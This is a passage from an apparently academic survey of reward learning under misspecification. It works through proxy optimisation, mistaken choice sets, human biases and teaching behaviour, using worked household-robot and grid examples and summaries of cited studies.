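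In *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth finds these conditions both too weak and too strong. Compactness alone doesn't guarantee a loss, because the ignored attributes may reach their minimums before utility falls below its starting level. If the recommendation system starts at 1, 1, 6 and 6, with a utility of 14, it ends at 14.1. Compactness also excludes every utility function with a lower bound, although proxies can fail for those too. Neth proposes the simpler condition that some ignored attribute is above its minimum today and every possible state with that attribute at its minimum is worse than today's. By the first theorem, optimisation then ends in a worse state than it started from. This condition is more convincing because it doesn't require losses to be unlimited, but it still doesn't show how soon the harm arrives.

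The person can do better if she can replace the proxy as the robot works. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that this isn't enough by itself, because a robot might destroy a large amount of an ignored attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy. In the worst case, the person can do no better than switch the robot off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an efficient robot, which reduces ignored attributes only as far as the proxy requires. At each update, the person lists the attributes that currently give her the most extra utility per unit of resource. If the robot moves slowly enough between updates, every step helps until the most valuable ignored attribute is worth as much at the margin as the listed ones. In the recommendation example, this happens when all four attributes equal 5, which is the best possible state. If the robot can also hold every ignored attribute constant,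 she can reach the best state in general by always listing the attributes with the highest and lowest marginal value.

Neth objects that this requires Ruth to measure every attribute and its marginal value, but people use proxies precisely because they can't do this. A further obstacle in an assistance game is that a robot without a feature for noise cannot add noise to the list, even if Ruth reacts to it every evening.

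Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, instead calculate how much information about the true reward a fixed objective must contain before a very capable agent can safely maximise it. Their lower bound is higher when arbitrary objectives are more dangerous to maximise. It is also higher when any given outcome is less likely to be attainable, because the designer must then identify more acceptable alternatives. For an agent that maintains a company's software, they suggest the objective would need millions or billions of terabytes of information. That figure depends heavily on the inputs. With a safety threshold of 0.5, a value of 0.01 for the term that reflects how arbitrary objectives perform, and a one-in-a-million chance that an outcome is attainable, the bound is only about 2.3 million bits, or 0.3 megabytes. The proof also assumes that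 the rewards of different outcomes, or of different known groups of outcomes, are independent. A reward built from features violates this assumption, because what the robot learns about noise on one evening applies to every other evening. They also prove that, under a mild condition, even a very small amount of information can make an agent useful if the agent optimises weakly enough.

### When the person is mistaken about the task

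Even with a complete list of features, a robot can fail if it and the person disagree about how the task works. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) gives the example of a robot that can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the person believes the reverse. The reward depends on which switch the robot presses, so any reward she would accept has to favour the switch she believes is safe. A robot that maximises that reward ends up in the unsafe state.

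Mechergui and Sreedharan's theorem generalises the example. In some cases, every reward that produces the behaviour a person expects in her model of the task allows an optimal robot to violate her expectations in the real one. The models can differ without causing this problem. If she could attach the reward to the safe end state itself, the same reward would work in both models. But they note that people often reward the method as well as the goal.

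In an assistance game, the person might press the switch herself. A robot that assumes she knows what the switch does would infer that she wants the unsafe state. Adding more rewards to Θ would not correct this, because the robot would still lack the hypothesis that she is mistaken.

Mechergui and Sreedharan conclude that their theorem rules out methods such as inverse reward design, which look for a single true reward behind the stated one. Their robot instead works out which states the person might expect it to reach or avoid, and asks her when it can't satisfy all these possible expectations. In simulated grids of up to 144 squares, it needed between 1.4 and 14.3 questions on average, depending on the task, and by design it never adopted a plan that violated her expectations. A simplified version of inverse reward design, which could not ask questions, violated between 0.9 and 6 expectations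 on average. The comparison favours the new method, which could ask questions and was given the person's mistaken model of the task in advance, whereas a household robot would have to learn that model from her behaviour.

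## Wrong assumptions about the options a person had

A robot with all the right features can still learn the wrong reward if it misjudges what else the person could have done. Freedman and colleagues illustrate this with a shopper buying peanuts. The shop sells a cheap pack in dull packaging and an expensive one with flashy packaging and fewer peanuts. The shopper notices only the flashy pack, so she buys it. If a robot assumes she saw both, it concludes that she likes flashy packaging, high prices and fewer peanuts.

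Suppose the robot starts with equal odds on two hypotheses. Under "likes flashy", the flashy pack is worth 1 more to her than the plain one, and under "likes value" it is worth 1 less. If the robot assumes she could have bought either pack, then with β = 2 the probability that she buys the flashy one is 0.88 under "likes flashy" and 0.12 under "likes value". The ratio is e², so one purchase moves the odds to about 7.4 to 1 in favour of "likes flashy", and ten purchases move them to almost 500 million to 1. But the flashy pack was her only real option, so the odds should have stayed even.

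### Five kinds of mistake

Freedman and colleagues classify these mistakes by comparing the options the robot assumes the person had with the options the person really had. The letter in each class name shows which sets contain the best option, meaning the one in either set that gives the person the most reward. In the A classes both sets contain it, and in the B classes only the robot's set does. The number shows how the two sets overlap.

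| Class | What the robot assumes | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Only some of her real options | It overlooks a pack she considered and rejected |
| A2 | All her real options and some she lacked | It adds a worse pack that she never saw |
| A3 | Some of her real options and some she lacked | It makes both of these mistakes |
| B2 | All her real options and some she lacked, including the best | It adds a better pack that she never saw |
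| B3 | Some of her real options and some she lacked, including the best | It adds a better pack that she never saw and overlooks one she rejected |

There is no B1, because a robot that only leaves options out can't include a better one that she lacked.

The peanut example belongs to B2 if the shopper would have preferred the plain pack. If she loves flashy packaging, the same mistake belongs to A2 and does some good, because the robot becomes 88% sure of the truth even though her purchase gave it no evidence.

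The classes leave out the case in which the best option is in the person's set but not in the robot's. Freedman and colleagues consider this case easy, because the person would take that option and the robot would see her do something it had thought impossible. The robot should then revert to a safe baseline policy. If Ruth wheels the glasses in on a trolley that the robot didn't know about, her action has zero probability under every θ, so the robot can tell that the fault lies in its assumptions and not in its estimate of θ. The robot gets no such warning from the peanut purchase, because it already thought that purchase was possible. The argument also relies on the person always taking her best option. A noisily rational Ruth will sometimes leave the trolley and carry a single glass, and the robot will then learn from her trip without detecting its mistake.

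### What the experiments found

Freedman and colleagues tested each class in four simulated 20-by-20 grids. A route starts in the upper-left corner and ends at a goal square in the lower-right corner, or after 35 steps. Its reward depends on how much lava it crosses, whether it reaches the goal and how long it takes. The robot knows the weight on the goal and has a uniform prior over the other two weights that includes their true values. For each class, the researchers drew six random pairs of choice sets in each grid, 24 pairs in total, from routes that are optimal under at least one possible reward. The simulated person showed the robot the best route in her own set.

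The robot then updated its belief twice, once with the person's real choice set and once with the wrong one. The researchers compared the two beliefs using entropy, which measures how spread out the probabilities are. Entropy change is the entropy of the correct belief minus that of the wrong one, so a positive value means the mistake made the robot overconfident. They also computed regret, the true reward of the plan based on the correct belief minus that of the plan based on the wrong one. Regret can be negative, because a mistake can happen to push the robot towards the truth.

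| Class | Typical effect on confidence | Mean regret |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | Overconfident | 0.04 |
| A2 | Underconfident | −0.04 |
| A3 | Overconfident | −0.001 |
| B2 | Underconfident | 0.228 |
| B3 | No clear tendency | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so assuming the wrong choice set often made no difference to how well the robot did. The largest regret was 1.2 in A3 and 1.6 in B2, but 24.7 in B3, and the pair of choice sets that produced it accounts for half of the B3 mean. Mistakes of this kind therefore occasionally cause very large regret, but 24 pairs are too few to estimate how often.

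Randomly drawn choice sets don't resemble the mistakes that people and designers make, so Freedman and colleagues added a fifth grid with a more realistic mistake. Here the person considers only routes that end at the goal, because people can take "goal" to mean "end". The robot treats the goal as one feature among several, so the set it assumes has one extra route, which avoids the lava altogether and ends elsewhere. The person shows the robot a long route through lava, the best she can think of. The robot concludes that she rejected the lava-free route, and so forms a very inaccurate belief. The entropy change was −0.614, so the robot was underconfident, and the regret was 0.666.

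### Learning the opposite of the truth

The worst outcomes occur when the person's choice is the worst option in the robot's assumed set. Dividing the top and bottom of the Boltzmann formula by exp(β · R(c; θ)) shows why:

P(c | θ) = 1 / Σ exp(β · [R(c′; θ) − R(c; θ)]), summing over every c′ in C

Suppose the robot assumes the person had k options, and c is worse than all the others under the true reward. Every difference in the brackets is positive except the one between c and itself, which is zero. The sum is greater than k, so c has a probability below 1/k under the true reward. Under the opposite reward, −R, the differences change sign and c has a probability above 1/k. The robot therefore shifts its belief from the true reward towards the opposite one, for any positive β.

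This can't happen in the A classes, because the person has the best option and takes it. In B2, the robot's set includes everything the person rejected, and those options were worse than the one chosen. The robot can leave out all the worse options only in B3. Freedman and colleagues note one exception in B2, a person who had only one option and so rejected nothing, like the peanut shopper in their example.

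To see the difference between B2 and B3, suppose the shopper can also see a torn pack. She wants value, so the plain pack is worth 1 to her, the flashy one 0 and the torn one −1. She still doesn't notice the plain pack, and she buys the flashy one. With β = 2, the robot's odds depend entirely on which packs it thinks she saw:

| Packs the robot thinks she saw | Odds of the true reward against its opposite |
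|---|---|
| Flashy and torn (correct) | 7.4 to 1 |
| Flashy, torn and plain (B2) | 1 to 1 |
| Flashy and plain (B3) | 1 to 7.4 |

Freedman and colleagues give a similar example from the grids. The person has two bad routes and picks the one with slightly less lava. A B2 robot, which knows about both routes, correctly infers that she dislikes lava but wrongly infers that she likes long routes. A B3 robot assumes a set of options in which every alternative is shorter and crosses less lava, so it concludes that she wants the longest route and the most lava possible.

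### Why some mistakes cancel out

The mean regrets in A1 and A2 are equal and opposite, and Freedman and colleagues proved a theorem that explains this. Let G(C, c) be the true reward the robot obtains if it assumes the choice set C, sees the choice c and acts on its updated belief. If the person has the set X and the robot assumes Y, the regret is

G(X, c) − G(Y, c)

With the sets swapped, the person has Y and the robot assumes X. If she still chooses c, the regret is G(Y, c) − G(X, c), the negative of the first regret. If both arrangements are equally likely, the two regrets cancel and the expected regret is zero. The same proof works for entropy change.

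The theorem applies only if the person would make the same choice from either set. This excludes the B classes, because a swap would give her the best option and she would take it. It also excludes a noisily rational person, whose choice can vary even when her options stay the same.

The requirement that both arrangements be equally likely is just as restrictive, because designers err more often in one direction than the other. *I Know What You Meant* (Jonnavittula and Losey, 2020) points out that designers using inverse reinforcement learning usually assume the person could have demonstrated anything the robot is physically able to do. This can make the assumed set of options too large, but not too small.

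The theorem also casts doubt on one of the experimental results. Swapping the sets in an A3 pair gives another A3 pair, so if the researchers drew these pairs symmetrically, the expected entropy change in A3 is zero. The overconfidence they observed in that class may then be due to chance.

### Assuming too many options or too few

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large assumed set of options, because this makes A2 more likely and B3 less likely. Jonnavittula and Losey give the opposite advice. They consider people who control a robot arm with a joystick and can't make it do exactly what they want. For example, a user wants to keep a cup of coffee upright but can't avoid spilling at least 75% of it. A robot that assumes she could have spilled any amount, including none, infers that she wanted to spill the coffee.

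Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs assume that the person always takes the best option she has. Each option that the robot adds to the set it thinks she chose from can then only rule out more rewards. If the robot adds options she lacked, it may rule out the true reward and become certain of a wrong one. If it instead leaves out options she had, it never rules out the true reward, but in the worst case it learns nothing.

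Jonnavittula and Losey's proofs imply that a robot becomes overconfident when it assumes a person had too many options, whereas Freedman and colleagues found underconfidence in A2 and B2. Noisy choice can explain part of the disagreement. Suppose a shopper who saw one flashy and one plain pack bought the flashy one, and the robot wrongly thinks there was a second, nearly identical flashy pack. The robot now expects a shopper who likes flashy packs to pick each of them about half the time, so the odds that she likes them fall from 7.4 to 4.4. But Jonnavittula and Losey also found overconfidence in four simulated environments with noisy people, so the effect on confidence probably depends on which options the robot adds.

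In the Boltzmann model, the odds between two options don't depend on what else is available. A robot that compares a person's choice with only some of her real options therefore has less information but can still converge on the right weights. The economist Daniel McFadden published this theorem in 1978. Guevara (2026), in *Consistent estimation in logit models using historical choices as practical consideration set*, explains that the robot's estimates need a correction unless it is equally likely to select the same group of options for comparison whichever of them she chose.

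No comparable guarantee exists for a robot that assumes a person had more options than they did. Guevara simulated 1,000 people who each considered 10 of 100 options. A model that assumed they had considered all 100 got the ratio between two of their weights wrong by 32% on average, compared with 0.8% for a model given the options each person had considered.

The two recommendations conflict less than they seem to. The disasters in B3 happen only when the robot's set includes better options that the person lacked and omits worse ones that she had. A larger set restores the worse options but may also add more of the better ones she lacked, as in the goal example. The safest set contains only options she clearly had, including poor ones. If she chose the best of her real options, her choice is also the best in this set, so it can't count as evidence for the opposite of what she wants.

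Jonnavittula and Losey build such a set by adding small errors to the person's demonstration, or by working out what the arm would have done with fewer or steadier joystick commands. They tested this with ten students, who taught a robot arm three tasks in which the controls prevented them from showing what they wanted. The robot estimated the reward more accurately, and had lower regret against the best possible trajectory, than when it assumed that people could demonstrate anything. However, all three tasks limited the students in this way, so the study doesn't show how much a capable teacher would lose with this method. McFadden's theorem doesn't generally cover the method, because the alternatives depend on what the person demonstrated.

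*When a Robot is More Capable than a Human* (Li, Jain and colleagues, 2025) avoids specifying a choice set. The robot learns from demonstrations how close each situation is to the goal, ignores which actions the person took and looks for faster ways to make progress. On a real arm, it finished a pick-and-place task in 12 seconds, compared with 100 seconds for a robot that imitated the demonstrations. This works when the joystick caused the slow movements, but if the person moved slowly because she wanted the robot to be careful, the method could discard what she was trying to teach.

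### Finding out what the options were

A robot could try to learn a person's options by watching what she does. Jonnavittula and Losey show that this can be very slow, because people rarely demonstrate their worst options. If a user can either tilt a cup or flip it over, and β = 5, the robot has at most a 29% chance of seeing her flip it in 50 demonstrations.

Guevara's results are more encouraging because they suggest the robot may not need to see every option. He used only the options each simulated person had chosen before. With five earlier choices per person, the error in the ratio of the weights was 4.6%, too small to distinguish from chance, and with twenty it was 0.8%. The method has two weaknesses that matter for a household robot. When the options' attributes changed between choices, five earlier choices gave an error of −13%. Even when the attributes stayed the same, five earlier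 choices gave the right ratio but made the weights themselves much too small, for example 0.185 instead of 0.5, so a robot using them would underestimate how much the person cares.

The robot can also offer the options itself, for instance by asking the person to compare two routes. Jeon and colleagues call such a choice set explicit. But records of these choices can mislead a robot that pools data from many people. *Choice Set Confounding in Discrete Choice* (Tomlinson, Ugander and Benson, 2021) gives an example in which a quarter of the population are cat people and the rest are dog people. Dog people are more likely to see fish among the pets on offer. In the data, the share choosing a dog is 50% without fish and 70% with fish, although nobody's preference between cats and dogs depends on the fish. If everyone saw the same pets, the share would be 62.5% in both cases.

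Tomlinson and colleagues found the same problem in real hotel bookings. Many users see hotels that already match their tastes and pick the cheapest, so a model trained on their bookings overestimates how much they care about price. The error shrinks when the model gives more weight to choices users made from sets they were unlikely to see, if the data include whatever determined what each user saw. *Learning Preference from Observed Rankings* (2026) describes a related problem in rankings and consumption data, which contain a comparison only if the person came across both items. A model that doesn't account for this treats what people encountered as evidence of what they like.

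Another approach is to infer the choice set together with θ. Suppose the peanut robot gives equal probability to "she sees both packs" and "she never notices the plain one". After two flashy purchases, the odds for "likes flashy" are 1.75 to 1, but after twenty they are back down to 1.08 to 1. With β = 2, even a shopper who likes flashy packaging would probably have bought the plain pack at least once in twenty trips if she had seen it. The robot therefore concludes that she hasn't noticed it and remains uncertain about what she likes. Guevara notes that this becomes impractical with many options, because the number of possible choice sets doubles with each added option. A hundred options give more than 10^30 sets.

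Freedman and colleagues also propose that the robot check its assumed choice set with the person. In the peanut example, it would only have to ask the shopper whether she had seen the other pack.

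## Wrong assumptions about how people choose

Even if the robot knows every option Ruth had, it can be wrong about how her reward leads to her choice. It may put the wrong β into the Boltzmann formula and so misjudge how reliable her choices are. Ruth may also systematically depart from the formula, for example by caring too little about the future.

### Taking her choices too seriously

Suppose again that Ruth wants care or speed with equal probability, and that her real β is 1. She has a 73% chance of making the trip that suits her. After one trip, a robot that assumes β = 5 is 99.3% sure of her reward, but it is wrong 27% of the time.

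In this example, each trip with a single glass adds β to the log-odds of *care*, and each trip with a tray subtracts β. If the assumed β is five times too high, the log-odds are always five times too large. After three trips, the robot is at least 99.3% sure of one reward or the other, and 18% of the time it is sure of the wrong one.

Overconfidence matters most when the robot decides whether to ask. Suppose that after one trip the robot can ask Ruth what she wants, at a penalty of 1, before it makes its own ten trips. The ten trips are worth 10 if the robot has the right reward and 0 if it has the wrong one.

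| β the robot assumes | Its confidence after one trip | How often it is right | Gain it expects from asking | Real average gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 73% | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| 1 | 73% | 73% | 2.7 | 2.7 |
| 2 | 88% | 73% | 1.2 | 2.7 |
| 5 | 99.3% | 73% | 0.07 | 2.7 |

Only the robot in the last row doesn't ask, and it loses 1.7 on average as a result. More trips would correct its mistakes, because the log-odds still drift towards the truth. (A robot that acts on its most probable hypothesis without weighing the others would carry the same things for every β in the table.)

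More evidence doesn't help if the robot already knows part of Ruth's reward and is estimating how much something else matters to her. Suppose it knows that each minute saved is worth 1 to her and is learning how much a rattling tray bothers her. The true penalty for the rattling is 3 and a tray saves 2 minutes, so using a tray is worse for her by 1, and she does it 27% of the time. A robot that assumes β = 5 would expect that rate only if using a tray were worse by 0.2, so it estimates the penalty at 2.2. In a bigger house, where a tray saves 2.5 minutes, it concludes that using one is better by 0.3 when it is worse by 0.5.

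### When a bias looks like a preference

Ruth can soak the roasting tin this evening, which takes 2 units of effort, or leave it dry overnight and spend 4 units scrubbing it the next day. By her own standards she should soak it. But in the evening she gives tomorrow's effort only a quarter of its proper weight, so the scrubbing counts as 1. With β = 1, she leaves the tin dry on 73% of evenings.

The robot knows the effort of soaking and the correct β, but it assumes that she gives tomorrow its full weight. It can therefore explain her behaviour only by inferring that scrubbing lowers her utility by 1. When it has a few minutes free, it can soak the tin or bring her a cup of tea, which is worth 2 to her. It brings the tea every evening, which leaves her 2 worse off each time than if it had soaked the tin.

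The robot's predictions give it no warning. It expects her to leave the tin on 73% of evenings, and she does, so its divergence is zero. At least three different people would behave in this way:

| What Ruth is like | Real cost of scrubbing | Cost she considers in the evening | Evenings she leaves the tin |
|---|---|---|---|
| She hardly minds scrubbing | 1 | 1 | 73% |
| She neglects tomorrow | 4 | 1 | 73% |
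| She wrongly expects the tin to rinse clean | 4 | 1 | 73% |

Other situations can distinguish the three Ruths. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a common pattern in which people prefer $110 in 31 days to $100 in 30 days, but sometimes take the $100 once the 30 days have passed. Similarly, a Ruth who neglects tomorrow would tend to choose soaking if someone asked her a day ahead, when the downsides of both choices lie in the future. The other two would still tend to leave the tin. To learn from her answer, the robot needs a hypothesis in which she neglects tomorrow.

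Correcting for the wrong bias is also risky. Shah and colleagues give the example of a student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks and misses the deadline after several late nights. The student misjudged how long the work would take. A robot that attributes all mistakes to impatience might instead infer that the student enjoys writing through the night, and delete the draft so that the student can write it again.

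In *Human irrationality*, Chan, Critch and Dragan (2021) compared these risks in simulations. They gave a robot the correct model of people with various biases, then made it treat everyone as a Boltzmann chooser with β = 10. The wrong model did far more damage than any difference between the biases. In one of their grids, a short-sighted person walks to a small reward because she can't see a larger one further off, and the robot infers that the two are worth about the same. Since β = 10 assumes nearly perfect choice, some of the damage may come from overconfidence rather than from mistaking the kind of bias.

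### How much harm a small error can do

Nobody will ever have a perfect model of human choice, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to a nearly correct reward. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) proves two results that suggest opposite answers.

The pessimistic result is that, for any set of observed actions, one can construct a person who fits the robot's model almost perfectly but whose reward the robot gets badly wrong. In the simplest example, a person picks a number between 0 and 1. She wants low numbers if θ is near 0 and high ones if θ is near 1. The robot assumes a Boltzmann human, sees her pick a number just below 1 and infers that θ is near 1. In fact θ is near 0, but she has a quirk that makes her a billion times more likely than the model predicts to pick from a tiny interval around that number. If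 the interval is 10^−12 wide, she picks from it less than one time in a thousand, and the divergence between her and the robot's model is only about 0.01. Narrowing the interval brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero, while the robot's error stays almost as large as the range of θ allows.

Hong and colleagues consider this unlikely in practice, because the quirk has to occur in exactly the situations the robot happened to observe. The data are also unrepresentative. If the robot kept watching, more than 999 in 1,000 of her choices would follow the ordinary pattern and move its estimate back towards 0.

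Their optimistic result assumes that θ is identifiable and that the probabilities of actions are strongly log-concave in θ. For each action, the logarithm of its probability must then curve downwards as θ changes, with a curvature of at least some constant c, so it can have only one peak. For a robot with unlimited data, the bound follows quickly. Write θ* for the true reward parameter and θ̂ for the one the robot learns, which is the one with the smallest divergence D. Because of the curvature, the divergence rises by at least (c/2) · (θ* − θ̂)² between θ̂ and θ*. Since D(θ̂) can't be negative,

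(θ* − θ̂)² ≤ (2/c) · D(θ*)

Here the divergence D(θ*) measures how badly the human model predicts the person when it has the right reward. Halving D(θ*) halves the bound on the squared reward error. The bound on the reward error itself shrinks only as the square root of D(θ*), so cutting that bound to a tenth requires cutting D(θ*) to a hundredth.

Ordinary behaviour can violate log-concavity. In one of Hong and colleagues' grids, going up is the best move when θ is between 0 and 4 or between 6 and 10, but not in between. If a robot sees someone go up, θ could be in either range, and a small error in the robot's model can make it infer the wrong one.

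They also derive limits on D(θ*) for a person who discounts the future too steeply or has false beliefs about how the world works. These limits grow in proportion to the size of the bias but can be too loose to be useful. With five possible actions, a largest reward of 3, and discount factors of 0.98 for the robot's model and 0.9 for the person, the formula guarantees only that the divergence is below 1,200. For comparison, the robot that became certain of "wants quick" had a divergence of 0.075.

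The experiments are more encouraging than the formula. In three small grids, simulated people underestimated the chance of slipping or discounted the future too steeply. In a game about landing a spacecraft, they misjudged the engines or were still learning to fly. In all these tests, small divergences went with small reward errors. Hong and colleagues also recorded ten people playing the landing game. The players tended to misjudge gravity and crash before they had moved far enough sideways. The researchers trained a program to imitate the players and treated it as the true human. As they moved the robot's model of the human from near-perfect play towards this program, the reward error fell.

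These tests were easy in two respects. The robot had to learn only one number, either the value of a goal or the position of the landing pad. Its model of real players also moved directly towards the truth as it improved, whereas a designer who corrects one bias may leave another in place or add a new one.

### Which errors the standard models tolerate

Skalse and Abate (2022), in *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study which of these errors are harmless. The robot assumes one model of choice, f, while the person follows another, g. They call f robust to g if a robot with unlimited data always learns a reward equivalent to the true one. The definition also requires that the robot learns such a reward when the person does follow f, and that g never produces behaviour that f rules out.

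The analysis uses two standards for whether a learned reward is equivalent to the true one. The strict standard requires both rewards to rank all policies, or rules for what to do in every situation, in the same order. The looser standard requires only that the same policies come out best. Besides perfect choice and the Boltzmann model, the analysis covers maximum causal entropy, in which a person gets a bonus for being unpredictable.

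| Model the robot assumes | Errors that preserve the whole ranking | Errors that preserve the best policies |
|---|---|---|
| Boltzmann | A wrong β | Any person who takes every action sometimes and the best actions most often |
| Maximum causal entropy | A wrong weight on unpredictability | A set with no simple description |
| Perfect choice | None | None |

A wrong β preserves the ranking because the robot can compensate by scaling the whole reward up or down. The rattling tray example is consistent with this, since the robot ranked the options correctly in the house where it watched Ruth and went wrong only in a different house. Ruth's behavior with the roasting tin doesn't fit the Boltzmann model, because she usually leaves the tin even though that is the worse option.

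None of the standard models tolerates a wrong discount factor or a wrong belief about how actions change the world. Skalse and Abate found the sensitivity to the discount factor surprising, because designers often pick it more or less arbitrarily. To see how a wrong discount factor does harm, suppose every situation s has a number Φ(s), and each step from s to s′ earns an extra γ · Φ(s′) − Φ(s), where γ is the discount factor. If the person discounts by the same γ, the extra rewards cancel except for −Φ(s₀), where s₀ is the starting situation. This is the same whatever she does, so the extra rewards don't affect her behaviour, and the robot can't tell whether they are part of her reward.

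If the robot assumes γ′ while the true factor is γ, the extra rewards it considers harmless really add up to

−Φ(s₀) + (γ′ − γ) · Σ γ^t · Φ(s at step t + 1), summing over t = 0, 1, 2, …

The sum depends on what she does, and Φ can be arbitrarily large. If γ′ = 0.91, γ = 0.90, and Φ is 1,000 in the kitchen and 0 elsewhere, every step that ends in the kitchen earns an extra 10. A robot could then learn a reward that explains everything it saw, even though the best plan for that reward under the true discount factor is to stay in the kitchen.

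In 2022, Skalse and Abate presumed that a nearly correct discount factor would still give a similar ranking, but left the question open. Their 2024 paper, *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, replaces the yes-or-no standard with a distance between rewards. To compute it, they remove the parts of each reward that can't affect the ranking of policies, scale what is left to length 1 and take half the distance between the results. The distance is 0 between two rewards that rank all policies the same way and 1 between a reward and its opposite. A model is ε-robust to an error if the learned reward is always within ε of the true one. They conclude that very mild errors in the model of choice can lead to very large errors in the reward.

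Skalse and Abate also criticise Hong and colleagues for measuring the distance between rewards by the squared difference between their parameters. If one reward gives two options 0.01 and −0.01, and another gives them −0.01 and 0.01, the Euclidean distance between the rewards is only about 0.03, although they rank the options in opposite order. Multiplying a reward by 100 can move it much further than that without changing any decision. They also object that Hong and colleagues assume a single best-fitting reward, when usually many fit equally well.

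Much of the disagreement comes from how many rewards the robot may consider. Skalse and Abate's worst cases require a set of possible rewards flexible enough to include a term like Φ, and a robot with only one number to learn doesn't have that flexibility. They note that if the reward is known to attach to a single step, a wrong discount factor no longer changes which policies are best. A designer can therefore make learning more stable by keeping Θ small, but a small Θ is more likely to omit what the person wants.

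### Learning the bias from behaviour

The robot might instead learn how Ruth chooses at the same time as what she wants. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that her behaviour isn't enough to determine both, even if the robot prefers simple explanations. They model a person as a reward and a planner, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes all the person's biases. For any reward and any behaviour, some planner turns one into the other, because a planner can ignore the reward and produce that behaviour anyway. A robot that treats every planner as possible therefore can't rule out any reward. Whatever it then does, its regret against the best policy is, under some reward, at least half the largest regret possible.

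The usual solution to such problems is to prefer simpler explanations. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that describes the reward and the planner, and they find three very short explanations that fit anybody's behavior. Ruth may want nothing and behave as she does anyway. She may get a reward of 1 for whatever she does, and always take the action with the highest immediate reward. Or she may get a reward of −1 for whatever she does, and always take the action with the lowest immediate reward.

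Any explanation has to reproduce Ruth's behaviour, so its program can't be much shorter than the shortest program for the behaviour alone. Each of these three explanations adds only a few lines to that program. A sensible explanation, such as that she hates scrubbing but gives too little weight to tomorrow, can at best be about as short. Simplicity also doesn't rule out the explanation that she wants the glasses smashed and acts against that wish, because reversing the signs of both the reward and the planner barely lengthens the program.

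Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that sensible explanations are much longer, because they have to record which choices were mistakes and how serious each was. They cite an experiment in which people's social security numbers influenced what they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A full account of someone's preferences would have to specify such details. People also disagree about what counts as irrational, and sometimes change their minds. These observations support the conjecture but don't prove it. The formal results also depend on the programming language, since one could design a language in which the sensible explanation is a single character.

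They conclude that the robot needs some assumptions about rewards or planners that it can't get from observation. Shah and colleagues tested how much such assumptions help. They assumed that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks. In one case they also assumed that the robot knows the person's reward in some of the tasks, and in the other that the person plans almost perfectly. They used a neural network to model the planner. In the second case they first trained it on simulated perfect choosers, then adjusted it and the rewards together to fit the person's behaviour.

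The simulated people moved around small grids. Some planned perfectly, while others were impatient, short-sighted, overconfident or underconfident, and each type also had a noisy version. The table shows how much of the best possible reward the robot obtained by planning with what it had learned, averaged over all the simulated people. Every row used the same kind of network as the planner.

| What the robot assumes | Share of the best possible reward |
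|---|---|
| People choose perfectly | 67.0% |
| People are Boltzmann choosers | 79.7% |
| It can learn the planner from tasks with known rewards | 89.5% |
| It can learn the planner by starting from near-perfect choice | 86.4% |
| It can learn the planner and rewards together without a starting point | 2.6% |

The last row is what one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's argument. The rows above it show that fairly weak assumptions can make a large difference, although knowing the reward in 7,000 of 8,000 tasks is a strong assumption. Shah and colleagues were cautious about the gains because a neural network plans imperfectly. When they replaced it with an exact planner that assumed near-perfect choice, then for all six types of people without noise, the robot did better than the one that had learned from known rewards. But the exact planner did very badly with several of the noisy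 types, and its overall average was 71.9%. No real people took part, and a real person may well have different biases in different tasks.

Shah and colleagues also tested how well each robot predicted people's actions in new grids. With the perfect planner, the robot that had no starting point predicted 72.4% of actions, compared with 63.6% for the one that started from near-perfect choice. The robot with no starting point predicted more actions even though the rewards it had learned were almost useless.

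### People who may or may not be teaching

A person who knows that a robot is watching may choose actions to teach it, like the person who made one paperclip and one staple to show that she wanted a mixture. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) examine what happens when a robot is wrong about whether someone is teaching. In their example, a robot has to learn whether it may walk on the grass. If walking on the grass is allowed, a person who isn't teaching uses the grass and the pavement equally often, while a teacher always walks on the grass to show the robot that it's allowed.

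Suppose the robot starts with even odds that walking on the grass is allowed, then sees someone take the pavement. If it assumes she isn't teaching, it lowers that probability to 1/3. If it assumes she is, it becomes certain that the grass is forbidden, which is unjustified if she was just walking. If the robot instead mistakes a teacher for someone who is just walking, it only learns less than it could.

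Milli and Dragan prove that, in any game where both players receive the same payoff, a robot that wrongly expects a teacher never does better than one that wrongly expects a person who isn't teaching. A literal robot, which assumes that the person isn't teaching, does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who isn't teaching, because the teacher adapts her behaviour to help it. With someone who isn't teaching, the literal robot has the right model, so it does at least as well as a robot that expects a teacher.

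They then used data from sixty people who had moved through grids with coloured tiles, some of which lost them points. Some of the participants knew that a learner would see their route. The literal robot inferred the reward even from these participants slightly more accurately than the robot that modelled people as teachers, although the difference was not statistically significant. One reason may be that people teach inconsistently. The teacher model fit better than the literal model for only 70% of the participants who were supposed to be teaching. In simulations with a mixture of this kind, the accuracy of the robot that used the teacher model fell to 90%, which explains only part of its poor performance.

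Giving that robot a more accurate model of people didn't help. Milli and Dragan use a small example to show that a model that predicts behaviour better can even make inference worse. The example has two hypotheses and three kinds of behaviour, only one of which is possible under both. One model matches the observed frequencies exactly and gives the data four times as much probability as a less accurate model does. The less accurate model overstates how often the ambiguous behaviour occurs under the second hypothesis. But two of the three ambiguous observations came from that hypothesis, so the error improves the robot's guesses on balance. The less accurate model gives the true hypotheses a joint probability of 0.148, compared with 0.125 under the exact model.

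The same caution applies to the imitation model that predicted Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft players so well. Its accurate predictions alone don't make it a better guide to what the players wanted to build. Milli and Dragan suggest that designers could build simpler robots that people find easier to teach, instead of giving robots more and more elaborate models of teachers.

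## Following orders or acting on inferred preferences

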